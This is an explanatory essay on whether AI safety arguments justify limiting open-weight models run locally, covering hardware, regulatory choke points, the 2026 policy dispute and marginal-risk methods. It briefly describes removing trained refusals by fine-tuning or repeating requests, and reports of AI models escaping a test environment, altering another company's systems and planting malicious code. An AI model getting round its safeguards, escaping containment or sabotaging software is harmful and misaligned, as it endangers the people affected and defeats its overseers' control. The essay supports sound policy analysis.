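# Could AI Safety Arguments Be Used to Restrict Running Models Locally? How Open-Weight Release Has Been Argued and How to Judge a Proposed Limit

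## What open weights are and what it takes to run a model yourself

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download them, change them and run the model on their own hardware. Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have all released models this way. Many researchers and some governments argue that the most powerful AI models need controls because people could use them to break into computer systems or build weapons. Whether this argument extends to a model on your own computer depends partly on law and partly on evidence about risk, but assessing it first requires knowing what the downloaded file contains and what hardware can run it.

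### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A language model converts input text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored values in a fixed pattern, and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The stored values are called weights, or parameters. They start as random numbers, and training adjusts them gradually until the predictions are good. Running the trained model is called inference.

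The weights come as a set of files, separate from the program that does the arithmetic. Free programs such as llama.cpp can load the weights of many different models. A person with the files, one of these programs and a large enough machine can run the model themselves, which is called local inference, without an internet connection or anything more from the developer.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples, to change how it behaves. It costs far less than the original training. The American startup Reflection AI used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks on a single stage of training Beam, its first open-weight model, according to Marshall (2026) in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. Fine-tuning Muse Glimmer, a smaller model of 30 billion parameters that Meta published in August 2026, takes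 far fewer chips. *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), by Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, reports that a light fine-tune takes one data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory and a full fine-tune takes eight. A light fine-tune trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged, while a full one can change every weight. Anyone with a credit card can rent eight chips by the hour, but very few organisations can assemble ten thousand. The comparison is rough because Beam is a much bigger model.

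Most fine-tuning has ordinary aims. Reflection published fine-tuning recipes along with Beam's weights, and Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, gives the example of a startup that wants the model to program better. But fine-tuning can also remove the refusals that a developer trained into a model, even by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards while tuning it for something else, and standard tests often failed to detect the change. Reflection's release includes tools that help careful users measure how a customisation affects Beam's guardrails, but they don't stop someone from removing those guardrails on purpose.

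"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", though the press often uses the two interchangeably. Open source traditionally means that outsiders can see and reuse everything that went into a product. For an AI model, that would include the training data and training code, which many "open" releases leave out. Özcan and colleagues note that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without them. The missing parts matter less for judging risk than one might expect, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

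Licences also vary. Beam's weights carry Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence. Muse Spark Open, the larger model that Meta released the day before Beam, has tighter terms. Marshall reports that products built on it must display its name, and that a company with more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model as a service. For Moonshot's Kimi K3 release, research notes on Hugging Face titled *Kimi K3* list six code repositories under permissive licences and a more restrictive licence for the weights. However, a licence is a legal promise, and the licensor has to find a breach before enforcing it. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's earlier open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited.

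### What a developer gives up by publishing

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, or on a partner's, and sells access. Because every request passes through a machine that the developer or its partner controls, the developer can monitor use by logging requests and filtering both questions and answers. It can ban an account that keeps asking for help with malware. When somebody finds a way past the model's refusals, the developer can patch the model or its filters, and every user gets the new version at once. It can also withdraw the model altogether. These controls can fail, since filters miss things and a banned user can open another account, but the developer can keep correcting its mistakes after release.

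Publishing the weights ends most of the developer's control. When someone runs a downloaded copy, the developer doesn't see the prompts and has no account to ban. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the people it most wants to stop have the least reason to. It can take the files down from its own page, but thousands of copies remain on other people's disks. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, describes this as the lack of a "kill switch". That paper argues for more American open-weight models, so people on both sides of the policy dispute accept the technical point. The refusals trained into the model are still present in downloaded copies and keep working for users who don't try to remove them.

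Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how a developer loses control over who can use a model once it publishes the weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. The people it turned away had no access to the model until Moonshot published the weights, which let other organisations host and modify K3 without asking. Publishing the weights would have had the same effect if Moonshot had been turning people away for safety reasons.

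Most people who use a large open-weight model send requests to a hosting company instead of running it themselves. The host has some of the control that the developer gave up by releasing the weights, since it can log and filter requests and ban users much as a closed developer can. But a user who dislikes one host's rules can switch to another or, with enough hardware, run the model themselves.

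### How much memory a model needs

How much hardware is enough? For a first estimate, one sum will do:

bytes of memory = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. Developers commonly use 16 bits, or 2 bytes, for each parameter, so a model with 20 billion parameters takes 40 GB of memory, which is more than most laptops have.

Quantisation lowers the figure by storing each weight with fewer bits, in effect rounding it. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so some precision is lost. Deutscher describes the result as a trade of some output quality for hardware efficiency. Developers often publish quantised versions, as Reflection did with Beam, and users can make their own with free tools. In one of Hugging Face's demonstrations, Muse Glimmer, running as an automated assistant, finds or produces a 4-bit copy of itself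 and starts it on the local machine.

At 4 bits, each parameter takes half a byte, so the 20-billion-parameter model shrinks to about 10 GB. This is roughly the size of the smaller version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which Fortune (2025) reported as the company's first open model since GPT-2. Beam, with 501 billion parameters, needs about 250 GB, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, needs about 1.4 TB.

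Real files are somewhat larger. Moonshot publishes the K3 weights in a 4-bit format, but the cloud company Hyperstack measured the download at 1,560.94 GB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Such formats store an extra scaling number for each small block of weights, and developers often keep sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. The machine also needs room for its operating system and for the text the model is working on, which can take many gigabytes if it is long. The sum is therefore best treated as a minimum.

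The three largest models in the table below use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. They are "mixture-of-experts" models, in which much of the network consists of parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. In K3, the router selects 16 of 896 experts, according to Hyperstack. NVIDIA gives K3's active parameters as 104 billion, under 4 per cent of the total. All the experts still have to be loaded into memory, because the router makes a new, unpredictable selection for every token and will use a great many of them over a page of text. ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6* makes the same point about K3's predecessor, which has a trillion parameters to load but needs only about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 32 billion.

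The small active share makes the model faster. To produce a token, the chip must read the active weights from memory, so its memory speed limits how many tokens it can produce per second. Apple (2026) rates its top Mac Studio, a desktop workstation launched in August 2026, at 1.2 TB per second. Beam's 23 billion active parameters take up about 11.5 GB at 4 bits, which allows at most about 100 tokens a second. If Beam had to read all 250 GB for each token, the limit would be under five. Actual speeds are lower, but the ratio explains why a desktop machine can now run models of this size at a usable speed. Software can also leave the experts on disk and fetch them as needed, which lets a model run on a machine with far too little memory to hold it. However, disks are so much slower than memory that a very large model run this way is too slow for most practical uses.

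| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | What holds the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 20-billion-parameter model | 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB | A laptop with 16 GB |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | A laptop with 24 to 32 GB |
| Beam | 501 billion | 1 TB | 250 GB | One workstation with 512 GB |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 1.6 TB | 408 GB | One or two workstations with 512 GB |
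| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | A group of servers, or four linked workstations |

Consumer hardware can run the models in the first two rows. Apple sells its smallest desktop, the Mac mini, with 16 to 64 GB of memory. Beam needs a high-end workstation. An RTX PRO 6000, Nvidia's professional graphics card, has 96 GB and cost between $6,500 and $9,500 when Wccftech looked at alternatives to Apple's machines. Beam would fill most of the memory on three of these cards. One Mac Studio with the maximum 512 GB is more than enough. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a setup of two such Mac Studios, which together "hold an entire model". The two have about a terabyte of memory in total, so the weights must be in a format well below 16 bits.

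According to the hosting company Northflank, Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on clusters of 64 or more accelerators (the specialised chips that AI servers use) and has published no minimum. That recommendation is for businesses serving many customers at once. A user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes a working installation on two servers with eight Nvidia chips each and about 103 GB of weights on every chip. The smallest setup with measured speeds, described by MindStudio, is four Mac Studios wired together with 2 TB of memory in total. It generates about 14.7 tokens a second, and took hours to build an app that a commercial cloud service built in about 15 minutes. K3 can therefore run in a private home if the owner can afford the hardware and tolerate the slow speed, but nearly everyone else would need to use it on rented servers.

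"Open-weight" therefore describes what the developer published, while "local" describes where the computation happens. K3 is open-weight but hardly ever run locally. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open lists the companies that run the model for customers separately from the sites that offer the weights for download. Open-weight models also vary widely in size. Among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face in mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found some that were about 400 times larger than others. A restriction on "open-weight models" could cover all of these or only the largest, and the effect on a person with a laptop would be very different in each case.

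The range of models that people can run locally also changes over time. Apple's 512 GB machines and better compression let people run larger models on a desktop computer, while distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, makes models that already fit more capable. Muse Glimmer was distilled from Meta's larger Muse. A rule based on what an ordinary computer can run today would cover a different set of models in two years.

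### Five points at which a limit can apply

Between the first training run and a person typing a question at home there are five places where a government could put a limit.

1. Training. The state can demand a licence, a report or a safety test before a developer trains a model above a certain size or ability. Later sections deal with how to measure size by the computing used. Such a rule falls on the few organisations that can afford a large training run, and it leaves existing models alone.

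2. Publication. The state can forbid a developer to release the weights of some models, or can set conditions for release. People at home lose access to future models and keep whatever they have already downloaded.

3. Hosting and download. Websites such as Hugging Face store the files, and other companies run the models for paying customers. A rule can require either kind of business to remove a model or to screen its users. The two need separate treatment, since removing a download page stops new copies and shutting down a hosted service stops people who never had a copy.

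4. Hardware and cloud. The state can restrict the sale of powerful chips or make cloud companies check who is renting them and for what. This could bite hard on Kimi K3. It could hardly touch a 10 GB model unless it covered ordinary laptops too.

5. Possession and use. The state can make it an offence to hold certain weights or to run them, or can regulate particular uses. Two very different groups are affected here, businesses that build a model into a product and private people running a copy they already have, and a rule can cover the first without the second. Only at this point does the law act directly on someone who has the file on a disk at home, and to enforce it there the authorities would have to learn what is on that disk.

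## Setting out the safety argument and finding how far it reaches

The argument for keeping very capable weights private is short, and the two sides agree on more of it than the tone of their debate suggests. Most of it appears in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published in July 2026. As numbered premises it runs like this:

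1. Some models can give, or soon will give, substantial help to a person who wants to cause grave harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a dangerous virus.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards trained into the model.
3. Publication is permanent, because nobody can call back the copies.
4. Nobody can watch what people do with a copy on a private machine, so nobody can step in when they misuse it.

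Therefore a developer should test a capable model before publishing its weights, and should withhold them if the tests find dangerous abilities.

Hardly anyone disputes the claims about removal, permanence and monitoring. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that stripping out a model's safeguards sometimes takes only minutes. In a demonstration it describes, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told a stripped Chinese model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, which shows that the refusal was gone, though not that the instructions would have worked. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of two open-weight models AISI tested, occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers only had to repeat the request a few times.

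The clearest evidence on monitoring comes from a crime that is already common. According to *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the Internet Watch Foundation has observed that people who generate sexual images of children prefer open models because the models run offline on their own devices. On permanence, Mcmurchie (2026) points out in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that safeguards become less effective over time. A model that resists attack today may be trivial to break in 2035, when instructions for a biological weapon will still be as deadly as they are now.

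The claim about grave harm is the one that needs evidence for each model, because it is true of some and plainly false of most. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11, although the network had no active defenders. AISI warns against inferring anything from these results about abilities outside hacking. The results give no reason to withhold a small model that summarises messages. They also don't show how much help an attacker could have got from other tools, which must be measured separately.

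"Test or withhold" also joins two conclusions that need different amounts of support. A realistic chance that a model is dangerous is enough to justify testing it. Withholding it requires a further judgement that the likely harm outweighs what people would lose. AISI lists some of the benefits at stake: users can host open weights privately, no provider can alter or retire the model they are using, and some safety research needs direct access to the weights. AISI describes the task as balancing benefits against security and refers to methods in training, auditing and access that could lower the risk, but it doesn't call for withholding.

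### From the publisher to a person with a copy

The argument so far concerns whether a developer should release a model it has not yet published. Publication is the last moment at which one organisation controls where the model goes, so a limit is most effective then. Afterwards, two of the premises become problems for the regulator, because a government will find it about as hard as the developer does to recall copies or monitor private machines.

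Somebody who wants to limit people running copies at home therefore has to add three claims:

5. A limit on lawful users also limits dangerous ones.
6. The authorities can enforce it.
7. The safety gained is worth what lawful users lose.

A rough inequality shows how they fit together. The limit is worth having only if

share of dangerous use prevented × harm that use would add > loss to lawful users + cost of enforcement

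Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people run a certain model and each would lose $100 a year without it, for a total of $100 million. Enforcement costs aside, a limit that prevents a tenth of the dangerous use is worthwhile only if criminals would otherwise use the model to do more than $1 billion of extra damage a year. If it prevents a hundredth, the threshold rises to $10 billion. An engineered pandemic would cost far more than either, so even a limit that prevents little of the dangerous use might be worthwhile for a model that could really help somebody start one. This is why biology comes up so often in a debate that is mostly about hacking.

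A leaky limit probably wouldn't stop a trained and patient group from getting a copy of the model. But Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, observes that most bioterrorists have been very bad at it, with a median death toll of zero in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups. People that inept might give up at a modest obstacle, though they might also fail even with the model's help.

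Lawful users would lose some privacy if they could no longer run models locally. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, describes using a local 35-billion-parameter model for "incredibly boring things", mainly operating software tools and summarising bulk chat messages. Running it at home is attractive because no outside company sees the data, and a hosted service can't fully replace that privacy, however cheap it is.

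### The exchange of July 2026

The claim that limiting lawful users also limits dangerous ones was debated publicly in the summer of 2026. Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July, and officials in Washington were discussing restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the later version of the letter, lists more names, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and the makers of Ollama and LM Studio, two programs for running models at home.

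The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that the developer loses control of them, and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they deny that prohibition is the right response. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses. Closed models can also fail or be breached, and if everyone depends on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. Open weights let many more people examine a model and develop safeguards for it. The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

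That last request is hard to reconcile with the permanence they have conceded, because by the time someone has demonstrated the harm, the copies are out. Alexander makes a better case for waiting than the letter does. He expects AI-assisted hacking and terrorism to begin with small incidents, and he thinks governments that ignore warnings tend to react strongly to a first disaster. He therefore argues that safety advocates should save their political capital for threats that give no such warning. He admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack before a large one. He doesn't discuss a second weakness, which is that a ban passed after the first disaster would restrict later models but leave the one that caused it on people's disks.

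On 27 July Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic develops the closed Claude models and is the most prominent company missing from the letter. Amodei writes that the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has, which could happen whether or not anyone publishes the weights. Misuse and badly behaved models are his second concern. He accepts that open weights may carry a greater risk of misuse than closed ones, but says that forbidding American businesses to use them would not reduce that risk, "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asks instead for tighter control of chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory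 safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

The head of the leading holdout therefore rejects the claim that a ban aimed at lawful business users would depend on, and so do defenders of open models. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, writes that a bad actor can very easily go on using banned models if China doesn't ban them too. Uren (2026) reads a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that the agencies no longer believe anyone can confine AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

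MacCarthy disagrees. MacCarthy calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea, but proposes outlawing particular models that have failed a safety assessment. Bad actors would still have to download the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of those companies. Some object that only outlaws would then have the models. MacCarthy replies that people say the same about guns, yet governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images to good effect.

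The comparisons with guns, copyright and child abuse images each fit model weights only in part. Somebody has to make each gun, and police can seize it, whereas anyone can copy a file of weights for almost nothing. Copyright law does cover files, and it shapes what large services offer, but a determined person can still find a pirated film. Laws against child abuse images come closest, because they punish possession of a file on a private disk. However, those images have no lawful use, while a criminal and a hospital can use the same weights. The Internet Watch Foundation's observation also weakens the comparison, because it concerns people who already face prison for such images and have turned to offline models partly because nobody is watching.

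MacCarthy's point about servers is stronger, especially for large models. Most people who want to misuse a model as big as Kimi K3 would have to rent machines from a company that a government can regulate. Someone who already has Muse Glimmer on a laptop needs neither Hugging Face nor Amazon. MacCarthy also concedes that servers and companies outside American jurisdiction remain a problem, and looks to cooperation with China to solve it. A limit on lawful channels would therefore hinder an impatient or unskilled person who wants a very large model, but do little against a foreign intelligence service or anybody with a small model on disk. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that examined Amodei's statement for its clients, likewise doubts that restricting access would stop sophisticated actors, though it finds his worries about hacking credible.

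Amodei and the signatories disagree more deeply about whether attackers or defenders gain when everyone has a capable model. The signatories say defenders do. Stout (2026) adds in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that a $200-a-month subscription to a closed model cannot protect billions of devices, while free local models could screen them for phishing and suspicious activity. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that attackers gain. His example is biology, where a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case.

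Neither document includes measurements, and both could be right about different fields. A software company can send out a fix within days of learning about a flaw, but nobody can deliver a vaccine that quickly. If the balance differs in this way, a rule that makes sense for biological knowledge may be a mistake for hacking, and a regulator would need separate tests for each. The time defenders have to prepare also matters. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, because defenders can use the better closed models during it. That lag was four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025.

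Confidence among supporters of open release has slipped a little since the summer. In the autumn of 2026 Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released its Mythos model with open weights, rather than holding it back because of its hacking ability. After a run of serious software vulnerabilities in October, he revisited the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stands by his view but is "nervous about it", and is no longer sure that "fine" describes an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software.

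### When the danger is the model itself

The argument so far assumes a malicious user, but another version does not. Many safety researchers worry about loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims that its operators didn't intend and they cannot stop it. A developer that sees signs of this in a closed model can shut the model down or retrain it. If the weights have been published, the developer cannot do either to the copies on other people's machines. On this view, developers should never publish the weights of a model that somebody must be able to switch off.

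This version of the argument supports restricting home users more strongly than the misuse version does. Taking a model from a careful owner does nothing to prevent deliberate misuse. But if the danger lies in the model itself, even a careful owner could cause harm by accident, so limiting lawful users would reduce the risk directly, without anyone having to tell them apart from dangerous ones.

This argument applies only to a model that can escape its owner's control and do serious damage, and the incidents so far involve closed models at least as much as open ones. MacCarthy mentions researchers' reports that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, without breaking into anyone else's system. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, still closed at the time, reached an outside company's internal systems during a test and altered them. Anthropic's Mythos 5, also closed, tried to plant malicious code in a public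 software project. Meta and Anthropic could switch their models off, which limits how long such an incident lasts but didn't prevent these two.

Alexander thinks nobody can permanently align an open-weight model but still considers the threat of a takeover from one limited, because the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead for several years. If the closed models turn out to be safe, they can help people study the danger and prepare for it during those months, and if they don't, they will cause trouble before open models do.

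danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, goes further. The post appeared on the forum LessWrong on 24 November, and its author, who discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, shares the fear of losing control. The danger it describes is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until nobody can contain the result. The remedy it proposes is to stop frontier development, which "does not require banning open weight models". According to the post, today's open models are neither intelligent enough nor able to work for long enough to improve themselves, and outsiders who download them lack the enormous computing power that AI research requires. The best internal models at the leading companies are far ahead, and the gap is probably widening.

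That last claim and AISI's finding that the gap is narrowing can both be true, because AISI compared the hacking skills of published models in July, while danielms is writing about AI research and includes models that the companies have not released. The argument about computing power looks the more durable of the two. Alexander makes a similar point about OpenAI's early plans to publish its work. In 2016 people feared that anyone with an open model could become their own frontier laboratory, but according to Alexander it has since become clear that they can use such a model but not improve on it.

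The rest of the argument holds only for "current" models, and a future open model may be able to do what today's cannot. A halt would also have to bind developers who publish their weights, or they would continue past the point where the closed companies had stopped. Even so, a halt would restrict training and could leave alone every existing copy and any later model below the threshold. danielms is right that someone can take loss of control very seriously without wanting to restrict what people run on their laptops.

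### Motive and merit

Critics often say the safety argument is a cover for business interests. They usually call this regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Closed developers do stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out two days before the letter. The article cites David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, among the critics who fear such rules would entrench the largest companies.

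Lambert aims the charge at one policy, the campaign against distillation. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of training on Claude's outputs through its paid service. Lambert says that Anthropic has shared little technical evidence, and that a ban on the companies it accuses would greatly strengthen its business. He also asks why a company with models as powerful as it claims cannot secure its own service. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt (2026), adds that if Amodei wants every capable model tested, a crackdown on distillation contributes nothing to safety, because a test would find a dangerous ability however the model acquired it. This is a good objection as far as misuse goes, but it doesn't address Amodei's other reason, that distillation lets China build stronger models than its supply of chips would otherwise allow. That reason has nothing to do with what people run at home.

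The other side has interests as well. Shepard (2026), reporting on the letter for Fortune, notes that wider use of open models would increase sales of chips from firms like Nvidia, which helped lead the campaign. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Meta may be an exception, since it had begun offering the closed Muse Spark 1.1 to developers on 9 July, but the overall pattern is clear. Many signatories sell hardware or hosting, or build products on free models. Google and OpenAI, which sell closed frontier models, signed only after their absence had drawn attention, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they believe. Lambert's own publication, Interconnects AI, is on the longer list.

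A company's commercial motives don't make a premise true or false. The Next Web lists Anthropic's commercial reasons for wanting Chinese models restricted and adds, "None of which makes the safety case wrong." Motives still help a reader decide which claims to check hardest. A reader should want outside confirmation when a company's evidence about its competitors comes from its own records, as Anthropic's does on distillation. The claim that users can remove safeguards is much better supported, because AISI, which sells no models, also makes it, and the companies behind the letter accept that they lose control of what they publish.

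It also helps to ask how much a proposal would burden the company making it. Mandatory tests for all capable models would apply to Anthropic's own model, Claude. A crackdown on distillation would do little harm to Anthropic and a lot to its competitors. That is a reason to ask for stronger evidence, though it doesn't refute the case for the crackdown.

### Whether mandatory tests would end capable open releases

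In a section headed "Mandatory safety testing is functionally a ban", Iaso predicts that officials would review models before release and that progress would end up confined to large companies. Masnick grants that there are legitimate reasons for tests, but expects a legal mandate to turn into expensive box-checking that only the largest firms can manage.

The tests can be cheap to run. One attempt at AISI's simulated network attack, with a generous limit on the model's output, cost about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures exclude the cost of the experts who build and interpret the tests, and they don't cover biology tests. Legal work and delay would probably burden a small developer more. Amodei speaks approvingly of industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities,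 and Iaso's 35-billion-parameter model looks like a candidate for that exemption.

For the most capable models, the effect of a safety test depends on what counts as passing. If the test checks whether the model refuses dangerous requests as delivered, most developers can pass, but the result means little because a user can remove the refusals afterwards. If testers instead remove the safeguards first and measure what the model can do, a closed and an open model of equal ability will get the same score. Only the closed developer can respond that it filters requests and bans abusers. Under this second test, a rule against publishing models above a certain score would block capable open models however carefully their developers trained them to refuse, while developers of closed models could continue above that score.

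Amodei says the question should stay open until the test results are in. He mentions promising ways of making open weights safer, including research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in a modular way. If a developer can leave a dangerous ability out of the published weights, rather than just train the model to refuse, an open model can pass a strict test. Hacking ability looks hard to leave out, since finding flaws in software takes many of the same skills as writing it. Alexander finds Amodei's statement ambiguous because Amodei praises open models without dangerous capabilities but doesn't say what should happen if open models gain dangerous hacking abilities, as the industry expects them to within a year.

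Iaso is right about one kind of test, but not about testing in general. A rule that only required developers to test models and publish the results would not stop anyone from releasing weights. A fixed limit on ability would in time stop every open release near the frontier, and its supporters ought to say so. Alexander asks the same of safety advocates whose policies would harm open models as a side effect. A limit based on added risk would be stricter than a publication rule but looser than a fixed limit, since it would rise as other models made the same abilities common.

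All of these depend on which countries take part. Amodei himself says that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective. If only the United States set a ceiling, American developers would have to stop releasing the weights of models above it, but Chinese developers would not. In July Lambert expected open models meaningfully more capable than GLM-5.2 to be banned or indefinitely delayed within six months. By October the weights of its successor, GLM-5.3, had been public for over a month, and he was describing it as an open model that had reached the level of Mythos.

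Some users fear that just owning a copy of a model will become a crime. Neither the letter's signatories nor Amodei proposes this. MacCarthy comes nearest, since "outlawing" a failed model could in principle cover possession, but the article proposes enforcement through websites and cloud companies. Stout notes that placing a Chinese developer on the government's export blacklist, as American officials have threatened to do, would not prevent an American from downloading its published model. For a person with a model on a laptop, a more realistic worry is that no better open model will follow. The file would still work, but software and hosted models would improve while it stayed the same, and a small business that had built a product on open weights would be affected sooner than a hobbyist.

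## Measuring how much risk a release adds

A model can be good at a dangerous task and still add little danger, because attackers may already get the same help from a search engine or another model. To judge a release, or a limit on one, somebody has to estimate the difference it makes. Researchers call this difference marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

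Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. The risk a release adds is the difference between the expected harm with the release and without it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the British government coordinated with experts from 30 countries, calls research that measures this difference "uplift studies". Typically, some volunteers attempt a task with a model's help and others attempt it without.

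Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate a model's total risk reliably. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that comparing two totals can still be informative when both are uncertain.

### Six steps, and how earlier studies scored

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for making the comparison. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta. That is worth knowing, because the method in effect puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges an added risk. It has six steps, shown here for scam emails written to fool one particular person:

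1. Name the threat. Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources? A lone scammer and a state agency work differently.
2. Describe the existing risk. Scammers already write such emails by hand.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and fraud laws.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk that remains after those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition, for instance with better filters, which may themselves use open models.
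6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how cheap models will become and how quickly criminals will adapt.

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The study of scam emails described the threat clearly but didn't examine whether the emails would get past email services' protections. A study of disinformation counted what propagandists would save on writing. It left out the cost of running fake accounts and avoiding moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues expect to be much larger. A study of pandemic viruses didn't compare its results with what people can find on the internet.

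The complete study concerned sexual images of children. To measure the existing risk, the researchers examined forums and found that less than 1 per cent of the material there was photorealistic and computer-generated. They traced most of the computer-generated images to Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, and explained why watermarks and other defences were failing. A study with an incomplete score doesn't show on its own that open models have made things worse, although its conclusion may still be true, as Kapoor and colleagues stress.

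Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. Closed models also offered limited protection, since a request to find a flaw in code looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. The closed ChatGPT and the open Llama 2 both found the error when given the same faulty code.

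They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person and run it on a phone or laptop, and there were already victims. The clearer case of added harm therefore came from models small enough for almost anyone to run.

The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024. It depends on the explicit assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 and the run of serious vulnerabilities in October 2026 are good reasons to redo that analysis and check whether those assumptions still hold.

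Few people seem to have applied the method fully. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) recommends comparing each release with existing tools and closed models, but notes that most evaluations still don't do so systematically. It adds that a comparison made on release day cannot determine how much harm will follow, because other people later fine-tune the model.

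Even a complete analysis isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also set aside the possibility of an AI takeover.

### How the baseline changes the answer

"The world without the release" can mean several things. Suppose a developer has built a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

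| What attackers have | Expected harm per year (invented) | What publishing the weights would add |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and ordinary hacking tools, but no AI | $100 million | $50 million |
| The open and closed models that exist today | $130 million | $20 million |
| Today's models, plus the new one as a closed service with safeguards | $134 million | $16 million |
| Today's models, plus the new one's published weights | $150 million | – |

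All three answers are correct. The $50 million is what AI has added in total, including through earlier models. The $20 million is what the world would avoid if the developer kept the new model to itself. The $16 million is the part due to releasing the model openly instead of selling access to it.

That last figure depends heavily on how well the closed service's safeguards work. If attackers can easily get round them, the harm from the closed version rises towards $150 million, and releasing the model openly adds almost no further harm. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a closed release is safe.

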